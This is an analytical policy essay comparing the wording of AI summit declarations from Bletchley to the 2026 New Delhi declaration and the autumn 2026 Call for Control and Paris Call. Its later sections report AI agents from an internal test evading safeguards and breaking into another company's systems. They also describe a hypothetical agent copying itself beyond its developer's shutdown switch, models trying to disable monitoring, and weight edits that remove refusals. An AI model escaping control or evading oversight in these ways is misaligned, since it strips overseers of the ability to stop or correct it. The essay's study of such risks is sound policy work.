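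eTrade for all, in an article defending the summit, describes "noted" as just short of ignoring the commitments. That is slightly too harsh for a neutral word, especially in a sentence that begins with praise. But the drafters used their warm verb for the meetings and their neutral one for the promises. "Voluntary commitments" most naturally refers to the companies' pledges. The ministers' own plan to identify thresholds did not even get a "note".

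### Did negotiators remove a warning?

The leaked draft lets readers check part of the drafting history. Transformer's article *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, reproduces a version dated 30 January 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy that officials in Brussels circulated on 7 February. The table compares both with the final text.

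| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Council copy of 7 February | Final text of 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Footnote limiting the text to civil uses | Not in the published copy | Present | Present |
| Work on AI governance elsewhere | Signatories "take notes of" it | Signatories "have worked towards a mapping" of it | Signatories "take notes of" it |
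| Risks | Information integrity only | Same | Same |
| Bletchley and Seoul | "commend" and "note" | Same | Same |

The draft had no warning, so negotiators did not remove one in the last twelve days. The one sentence that differs in substance is about governance, and it seems to refer to a French and Indian working group of 29 states, along with companies and other organisations, which met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes a map of the field that included safety frameworks. That material appeared under the two officials' names, and the other governments did not have to endorse it.

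The timing also rules out popular explanations that attribute the missing warning to speeches in Paris, including the American vice president's. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), all delegations had voted for the endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

The three conditions that the United States reportedly set might have come early enough to keep existential risk out of the statement. But if the report is right, the organisers ignored two of them, because the final text refers to the UN General Assembly twice and supports "an international discussion on AI and environment". Existential risk was already absent from the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. Only an earlier draft could show whether the French organisers had ever included it.

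### When an omission is evidence

Omitting a warning is evidence of a changed view only to the extent that governments would have included one if they still held the old view. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a government has stopped worrying about catastrophe. A government that had stopped worrying would always sign a text without a warning. If a government that was still worried would sign it half the time, the omission raises the chance only to one in three. If a worried government would sign it just one time in ten, the chance rises to about seven in ten.

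Most of the work is in judging how likely a worried government would be to sign a silent text. Three things help:

- whether the subject of the text called for a warning
- whether the governments had promised to return to the matter
- whether the same governments wrote both texts.

The leaders' declaration from Seoul, silent a day before the ministers' "severe risks", is a useful warning against reading too much into an omission.

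On the first test, the Paris statement had less need of a harm clause than the Bletchley Declaration, because it was a general statement about access, jobs and energy, while Bletchley was about frontier AI. A government worried about catastrophic harm could easily have signed it. The second test gives a different result for thresholds, because the statement was an obvious place to report progress on the ministers' plan or explain a delay. Its silence is therefore better evidence that governments had fallen behind on thresholds than that they had stopped believing AI could cause a catastrophe.

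### Who signed

The third test depends on the list of signatories, and published counts differ. The Élysée's list has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD and Hugging Face. The first 58 entries look like countries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also count 57 states in *Expert Comment*, a commentary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

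The list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) names Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) gives the same total. Cambodia may have signed later, since the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still sign (Business Recorder, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Neither list has the 61 countries that some reports give. For most purposes, "58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission" is the best description.

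Neither list includes the United Kingdom. Its name can cause confusion because it did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a RUSI commentary that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but a government's name may also be missing because it was slow to decide or sent nobody with the authority to sign.

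### Why the warning is missing

The number of countries involved is a plausible reason for the Paris statement's silence, but it explains less than it seems to. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that looking for the "smallest common denominator" among so many governments often produces a very weak statement. But only 13 of the 58 signatories had no connection to the earlier warnings. Besides the 22 Bletchley countries, Mexico and New Zealand had accepted "severe risks" at Seoul, and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley text on behalf of a bloc that includes 21 more of the Paris signatories. There is no sign that any of the other 13 objected to a warning, and the draft of 30 January did not contain one.

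The French hosts' priorities explain the silence better. President Macron wanted to present France as a centre for AI, and Fortune (2025) describes his "earnest pitch", backed by €109 billion in financial commitments. CSIS points out that when he set out a European model for AI, he chose intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out safety and fundamental rights. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that a banner in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul.

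Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said there was no evidence "today" of the risk that an AI system could escape human control, and separately described the period around the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment". She is often quoted as having dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction, and Transformer reported that she did so and saw "no evidence" for them. But her remark about evidence concerned only loss of control, not misuse such as help with biological weapons. She also told French Tech Journal, in *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks". Even so, an organiser who saw no evidence for loss of control had little reason to put it in a draft.

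The hosts chose the wider agenda, so it is hard to separate from these priorities. Safety was one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and governance. Bouverot described this as broadening the conversation. A wider agenda explains why a harm clause would take up less of the text, but six paragraphs had room for one sentence on severe risks. Its absence looks like a choice by the organisers that other governments did not press them to change. According to American Bazaar, Bouverot has since argued that universal agreement is unrealistic and that voluntary coalitions work better. If she already thought so in early 2025, she may not have seen the joint statement as the place for difficult subjects.

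### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The Times report *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* says that the Trump administration opposed the references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove them. CSIS also cites reported objections to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the environment.

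Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is good evidence of American policy, though he did not present it as an explanation for the US refusal to sign. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He added, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". An administration with this view is unlikely to have refused because the statement's warnings were too weak. A harm clause like Bletchley's might have given it another reason to refuse.

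The British government did explain why it didn't sign, in almost the same words each time. A spokesman for the prime minister said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated this two weeks later in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated it in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. All three said the government agreed with much of the statement.

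Nobody in government identified the passage the UK objected to. An unnamed British official quoted by PYMNTS said the UK had been unable to amend specific language. In April, Baroness Kramer asked Lord Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he promised to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Times that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

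Catastrophic risk could be part of the British objection, since "national security" can cover biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a remark quoted in RUSI's commentary. But neither the spokesman nor the two ministers mentioned catastrophe when explaining the refusal. Tasioulas and colleagues thought instead that the UK wanted to align itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU. The British wording is compatible with both readings, so it does not show that Britain refused to sign because the statement omitted the warning about catastrophic harm.

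### Critics and defenders

Many of the harshest comments responded to a draft leaked before the summit, but they apply equally to the nearly identical final text. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, objected that it had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He also thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if the US declined, the UK should consider declining too.

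After the summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) that leaders had missed an opportunity to take major risks more seriously. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Davies that the statement's weakness had "led countries not to sign". His explanation may be partly true of Britain, but it does not fit what is known about the United States.

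The summit's defenders disagreed with its critics about what deserved attention. Tasioulas and colleagues called the statement a "welcome shift" from rhetoric about existential threats to concerns such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. The economist Acemoglu (2025) wrote that the chance to discuss what people want from AI was "like a breath of fresh air". eTrade for all said the summit moved the debate from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones. It also saw the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as a sign of reduced ambition, but this is a weak argument because the Seoul ministers had used "statement" for a text full of references to severe risks.

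There is a good case for giving more time to jobs and inequality at an international summit, but it is less convincing as a defence of this statement. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who was concerned with existing harms, told Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms" either. On rights and freedoms, Galissaire said, signatories had "just committed to talking more". She was more hopeful about the planned observatory on AI's energy use, which Nick Moës of The Future Society described to Transformer as an "important step forward". The statement also welcomed a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries. Its practical plans were for studying effects and sharing resources, and none would restrain a dangerous system.

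### Does silence withdraw an earlier warning?

Any Paris signatory that no longer agreed with the earlier declarations could have said so in the statement, but none did. The signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential", which suggests that they had not rejected the summits' main conclusions. However, that praise does not repeat the harm clause or commit the 13 newcomers to a warning they had never endorsed.

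Other behaviour at the summit is also evidence against reading the statement's omission of catastrophic harm as a withdrawal of the Bletchley warning. China signed the statement, but its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, also spoke of working with other nations to ensure AI security, as PYMNTS reported. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, so the statement cannot show that either had abandoned the warning. The evidence for a change in American policy comes from Vance's speech.

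In November 2023, 28 countries accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm, and in February 2025, 22 of them signed a statement that did not repeat the warning. Governments dropped the warning from the summit text, but concluding that they no longer believed it would require evidence from outside the statement, such as a minister's speech, a change in national policy or a negotiating record.

The Paris statement's silence still made it harder to get strong language at the next summit. After Seoul, a delegation that opposed a warning would have had to explain why it wanted to break with two summits in a row, but Paris gave it a precedent with no warning and more signatories than either earlier text.

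## What the 2026 New Delhi declaration says about severe harm

The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 contains no warning of severe harm. It has even less language about danger than the 2025 Paris statement, which includes the words "risk" and "safety". The official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains neither of those words, nor "harm", "danger", "threat", "frontier", "misuse", "control" or "testing".

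The New Delhi declaration acknowledges only one unwelcome effect of AI, its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The declaration does not mention the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which the Paris signatories had praised.

### "Secure and Trusted AI"

The declaration's closest equivalent to a harm clause is a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It opens by calling secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The passage presents security as a way to get people to trust AI and use it more, and does not give preventing damage as a reason.

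In the next sentence, signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The wording is so similar that the drafters may have adapted the Bletchley sentence. If so, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and cut the reference to action.

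"Security aspects" could mean protecting AI systems from hackers and thieves, and the phrase "security in AI systems" later in the sentence supports that reading. The passage would then cover the theft of a model but not a model that helps someone grow a virus. "Security" can also mean national security, which would cover both. Governments that disagreed about the danger could each sign with their own reading in mind.

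Signatories then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Companies are the only group the passage names, and their measures are voluntary. Governments would presumably write the policy frameworks, but they do not commit to doing so.

The passage ends with the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons". This looks like the same project, so "safe" and "safety" seem to have dropped out of both names by the time of the declaration. It is unclear who wanted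 the change.

The Bletchley Declaration already covered cybersecurity and biotechnology, and in plainer words than the New Delhi declaration. This makes it hard to accept the essays' further suggestion that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include AI's security implications.

### Verbs and qualifiers

The table covers the security passage and the main undertakings in the rest of the text, using the same method as for Bletchley and Seoul.

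| Action | Verb | Who is to act | Qualifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | "Will work to" | Signatories | "while respecting national sovereignty" | None |
| Understand "potential security aspects" | "Noting" | Nobody named | None | None |
| Take measures on security | "Recognize the importance of" | Industry; nobody else named | "voluntary", "appropriate" | None |
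| Develop the Trusted AI Commons | "Recognize" | Nobody named | "voluntary and non-binding" | None |
| Develop energy-efficient AI | "Underscore the importance of" | Nobody named | None | None |
| Advance shared aspirations for the benefits of AI | "Remain committed to" | Signatories | None | None |
| Turn those aspirations into "concrete actions" | "Look forward to" | Signatories | None | None |

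Signatories "take note" of seven initiatives and documents but never "resolve" or "affirm" anything. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. A government would find it almost impossible to break this declaration, because the initiatives are voluntary and it could ignore all of them.

Some news reports described a stronger text than the official one. *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported a "cautious tone" on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions. The official text mentions none of these risks or ambitions.

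### Who endorsed it

The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Most other totals are earlier counts. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Sina's Chinese-language article *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) also gives 91. Colombia has since become the 92nd endorser. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

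The ministry's list includes the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. No text since Bletchley had listed both the United States and China as endorsers.

A government's signature on the declaration reveals little about what it believes. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, yet China endorsed the declaration. Finland and Norway also endorsed it, although it contains no warning, and seven months later they led the campaign for one by launching the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

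### Why the United States signed this time

The closest thing to an official American explanation is a speech by Michael Kratsios, who had criticized China's invitation to Bletchley and by 2026 was the White House science and technology director and head of the US delegation. He spoke on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, and did not mention it. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic.

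The wording may explain why an administration with these views could sign. The text does not mention existential risk or the United Nations, or use the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", all of which Washington had reportedly resisted in Paris. It addresses the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and natural resources, and it includes a reference to national sovereignty. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, notes that the line on voluntary, industry-led measures matches positions the Trump administration had already taken.

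Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests, more hopefully, that the signature might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the signature is weak evidence because the United States gave up nothing by signing. The United States also did not join either text on loss of control that autumn. It seems more likely that the declaration's wording had changed to fit the American position than that the United States had changed its position.

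Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its complaints about how the Paris statement handled global governance and national security apply at least as well to the New Delhi text.

### What the breadth cost

A joint text can include only what its most reluctant signatory will accept, so a host who wants more signatories usually has to ask for less. The summits seem to fit this pattern. At Bletchley, 28 countries accepted the word "catastrophic", while in New Delhi 90 signatories accepted a text without the word "risk". Of those 90, 41 had not endorsed the warnings at Bletchley or Seoul, either directly or through the EU. In Paris, the figure was only 13 of 58, so the breadth of signatories is a more plausible explanation for the lack of a warning in New Delhi than in Paris.

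The comparison is flawed, though, because Britain chose its guests, and nobody knows how many governments would have accepted "catastrophic" if it had invited 90. The order of events in 2026 also complicates the story. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, already contains the final text's security passage word for word, but its list of endorsers has only the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". India later delayed publication by a day, which its government said was to maximise the number of signatories. More governments signed during the delay, but the security passage did not change.

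The hosts may have left out a warning about severe harm to attract more signatures, or they may not have wanted one and gained signatures as a result. Either motive would have produced the same text, but an earlier draft might show which one they had.

India did benefit from the declaration. Singh and colleagues see the list of signatories as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win wide support for them. The declaration also kept the United States and China in the same process. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier AI development happens in the United States, "a little bit in China" and almost nowhere else. If he is right, those two countries' signatures matter more than the other 88 for any future agreement on frontier models. However, the declaration they signed in New Delhi does not mention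 such models.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew a harsher conclusion from the same list. She told the news agency AFP that the wide endorsement, especially by the United States, showed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". The American signature suggests that the text threatened no large AI company, but it does not show that companies shaped the wording.

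### What the companies promised

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

The companies made two voluntary promises:

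- to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity
- to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, especially those that developers have neglected.

Neither commitment is about severe risks, although Nolan's article covers them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The companies promised no thresholds, no tests for dangerous capabilities and no conditions for halting work. The second commitment's stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets, but it could also help indirectly with severe risks. A filter that blocks a request for help with a weapon in English may miss the same request in a language its developer rarely tests, and better multilingual testing might expose that gap.

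All seven international companies on The Asia Group's list had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Their New Delhi pledges did not cancel those commitments. But the new pledges do not mention the companies' safety frameworks, although the summit was an obvious occasion to report on them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned on AI safety, told Nolan, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," and said he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Kak was more critical. During the New Delhi meeting, she said in Dawn's *India hosts five-day AI summit as safety concerns grow* that most of the voluntary commitments companies make at these summits let them "grade their own homework".

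### Access first, or safety first?

The hosts wanted to discuss AI's opportunities, so they did not treat the missing warning as a failure. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit, "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI" (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). DT Next reported that Vaishnaw presented the company pledges as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance".

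Singh and colleagues make the case more fully. Earlier summits concentrated on how a few companies should build frontier models, but most countries will never build one. Those countries need computing power, tools that work in their own languages, and evidence of what helps in clinics, schools and courts. The essays argue that governments should not have to deal with safety before meeting these needs. Carnegie India has a stake in the argument, since it was a "knowledge partner" to one of the summit's working groups. But people without that connection also welcomed the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo she liked a framing that made it "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing".

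The case for putting access on the agenda is strong, but it does much less to justify leaving danger out. A pandemic that began with a model's help would spread beyond the country that built the model, and it would probably do the most damage where health systems are weakest. India had already endorsed "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "severe risks" in Seoul, so it had no objection in principle to such words.

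Severe harm was also discussed at the summit. Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report there, according to Brookings. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this made it into the official outcome.

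The declaration is no stronger on everyday harms. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's objection that the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop damaging uses of AI. Amnesty's examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, all of which can affect people in the countries the hosts wanted to help. In his speech, Modi called for watermarks on AI-generated content and more vigilance about children's safety, but the declaration contains neither.

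## Loss of control in the leaders' texts of autumn 2026

Seven months after the New Delhi declaration, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a one-page text mostly about risk. The Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed, followed on 9 November and includes the phrase "loss of control".

Both texts contain measures more demanding than any in the Bletchley Declaration. In September, leaders called for mandatory testing before release and asked states to explore a new international institution. In November, AI companies committed to building ways to shut their models down. Neither text contains "catastrophic", "severe" or "existential", so a comparison based on those words alone would rank both below the Bletchley Declaration.

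### What leaders had seen by September

The leaders said they were speaking up because they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", according to the copy on the Finnish president's website. They named no company, system or date. The description fits the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents from an internal OpenAI test, but the leaders may have had other cases in mind too, since they used the plural.

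Earlier declarations described harm as a possibility, as in Bletchley's phrase "potential for". By September 2026 a government could cite a real case, a break-in at a software platform. But the break-in was far less severe than a catastrophe, and leaders who relied on it as evidence may have found it hard to justify a stronger word than "serious".

They also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if risks outpaced human oversight. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over what he saw as reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company wrote on X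 that there was a 10% chance AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that month that they were slowing their own AI development.

Evan Hubinger's post on X was still in the Norwegian news a week later, when Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre spoke to the news agency NTB. He said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad and was ready to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly. Five days after the interview appeared, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call.

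Støre's comparison implies a stronger demand than the leaders went on to make. A government that learned an arms maker had lost control of its products would normally order it to stop. In the Call, leaders asked AI companies to develop safety protocols but did not ask them to slow down. They shared the fear behind the employees' appeal, that development would outpace oversight, but did not adopt its remedy. The Paris Call has no provision for slowing development either.

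### "Serious risks" in the Call for Control

In the Call's one-sentence harm clause, leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed".

"Poses" is more definite than "there is potential for" because it describes a risk that already exists. At Bletchley, governments used "serious" for the lesser of two degrees of harm and "even catastrophic" for the greater. The September leaders used only "serious" and did not define it. Their examples all involve computer systems, so a reader cannot tell how many people they thought might be hurt, or whether they had biological weapons in mind.

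The stated cause of the danger also changed. The Bletchley governments attributed the harm to the "most significant capabilities" of models, while the September leaders attributed the risk to rapid development. Their condition, "if not appropriately managed", allows a signatory to hold that fast development is fine as long as someone manages it well, and the text does not define good management.

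Further down, leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The sentence is worded as a rule but does not specify who has to keep AI under control or what should happen if they fail. "Remain" also implies that people have control now, which is a little awkward just after a description of AI systems getting round safeguards.

The title's phrase "control of frontier AI models" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that governments should regulate the companies, or that people should be able to direct and stop the systems. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), supports the second, technical reading, since its stated aim is to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control. Most of the requests, however, are about regulation.

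| Who should act | What the leaders called for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with sufficient access | Who makes the tests mandatory, and what follows a bad result |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Which incidents are serious, and how soon to report them |
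| UN member states | Exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Which thresholds, and who decides that a model has crossed one |

The ranking of verbs that worked for Bletchley does not include "call for". It belongs next to "encourage" because both are requests for action, though a call is more insistent. No sentence in the text begins with "we will" or "we commit". The leaders wrote that "we must address these risks", but that sentence covers industry and society as well as governments.

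The signatories belong to two of the groups they addressed, governments and UN members. A prime minister who signed the Call and then did nothing about sharing incident reports would be ignoring her own request, and critics could easily point that out. But she would not be breaking a promise, because she signed a request and did not promise to act on it herself.

News reports, including Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describe leaders as calling for mandatory testing. The leaders did use the word "mandatory", but in their request to companies. A company can require its own staff to run a test, but only a government can make the test compulsory for the company. If the leaders meant a legal requirement, they asked the wrong group for it, and they did not promise to introduce one themselves. The Call still goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration's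 statement on developers' responsibility.

The request about an international institution is the most ambitious part of the text. It includes a meeting of states if a model crosses a threshold, a response that was missing at Seoul. That response is modest, and it depends on thresholds that governments had still not agreed on. It would also work only if someone told the institution that a model had crossed a threshold, and a developer might prefer not to.

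Verification could help with that problem. In arms control, verification means checking that others are doing what they promised, often through inspections or shared data. It could also ease the fear that a rival will carry on in secret. But the leaders asked states only to "explore creating" the institution. States would have satisfied that request by briefly discussing the idea and concluding that no new body was needed.

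Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded on 24 September to what leaders had said at the UN. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). His headline, about reining in the "superintelligence race", fits some of the week's speeches better than it fits the Call, which does not mention superintelligence or a race.

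### Where the Paris Call puts "loss of control"

The Paris Call is several times longer than the September text, and its strongest words for harm appear in its provisions on evaluation, legal liability and incident reporting.

"Loss of control" appears in the provision on evaluation. In the version from Government.nl, governments, researchers and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused partly on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The text doesn't define the phrase, but the words before it give two possible causes. A system might gain so much freedom to act that people can no longer follow or stop it, or it might pursue something other than what they want. "Loss of control" is much harder to misread than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control".

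In the liability provision, policymakers recognise that laws need to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including when harm crosses borders. "Damages" usually means money that a court awards, but the sentence makes sense only if it means the harm itself. The plural may come from the French *dommages*. The stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

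The phrase "serious harm" appears in the provision on reporting, where the signatories saw value in sharing information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other "precursor signals of serious harm". A precursor signal is a warning sign, such as a model trying and failing to disable its monitoring during a test. Reporting such signs would allow others to act before anyone was hurt.

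The Paris Call has no harm clause like the Bletchley sentence, describing what could go wrong and how badly. The reader has to infer the signatories' fears from the planned precautions. President Macron was more direct when he announced the agreement, writing that AI was moving very fast and that there were "real risks to our collective security" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

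### What the signatories committed to

"Commit", which the Bletchley governments never used, appears throughout the Paris Call. The table covers its main undertakings. None has a deadline.

| Action | Verb | Who is to act | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | "Are committed to" | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "building on existing frameworks" |
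| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | "Agree" | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards | "Commit" | All signatories | Only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
| Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage | "Recognize the need" | Policymakers | None |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit" | Developers | None |
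| Support independent evaluation | "Commit" | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice |
| Implement mechanisms to shut models down | "Commit" | Developers | Only operations "within their control" |
| Align incident classification and share information | "Recognize the value" | Governments and companies | None |
| Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | "Recognize the value" | Governments and companies | None |
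| Offer secure channels for whistleblowers | "Commit" | Policymakers | Concerns need "reasonable grounds" |

The word "agree", though usually a treaty word, is unlikely to make the Paris Call legally binding. Companies signed it alongside states, and the obligation to publish findings is hardly definite, because each signatory decides which of its findings are non-sensitive.

The whistleblower channel is the only firm promise that policymakers make about their own actions. It is also one of the easiest to check, because an employee with a concern can find out whether the channel exists and protects her. A country that already has good whistleblower laws may not need to do anything new.

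The promise of "strict compliance" could be the toughest line in the text in countries where a national authority has set safety standards for frontier models. A company that signed the Paris Call has publicly accepted those standards, along with the authority's oversight and independent evaluation. The promise has no effect in countries without such standards, and the governments did not commit to writing any.

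Independent evaluation is the most heavily qualified commitment. Developers commit to support it only where it is appropriate, and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". Each qualifier gives a company another reason to decline. In September, leaders had asked for independent evaluation with sufficient access, without such qualifiers.

The Paris Call's provision on reporting commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a subject more than to specific action. It first states that they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Two sentences later, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies in the July break-in, both signed, but nothing in the text would require either to tell the other about a similar incident, let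 alone by a deadline.

### How far the shutdown promise reaches

The shutdown mechanisms received the most press attention. Developers promised to be able to stop their models "including during training and internal use", which closes the gap that ministers at Seoul had left for internal use. The Seoul terms would not have covered the July break-in, because it began in an internal test.

Suppose an agent in such a test copies itself to another company's server. The developer presses the switch and stops every copy on its own machines, but the copy on the other server keeps running. The developer has still kept its promise, which does not apply to copies outside its control. A shutdown mechanism can therefore prevent a loss of control if someone uses it in time, but may be of little use afterwards.

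The limit is reasonable, because no company can promise to switch off a system on a computer it has no access to, including a model that anyone can download and run. But the Paris Call requires developers to have the mechanism while letting them decide when to use it, and they did not say when they would. At Seoul, companies had at least tied their promise to halt to a level of risk. The Paris Call's examples also include "restrictions", so a developer might argue that cutting a model's internet access was enough.

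The wording is weaker still for open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run and modify. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they promise no particular safeguard. The risk is hard to address because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

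### CeSIA's criticism

CeSIA, a French non-profit that works on AI safety, said the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc reported the criticism on 10 November and pointed out that the text contains no shared risk limits.

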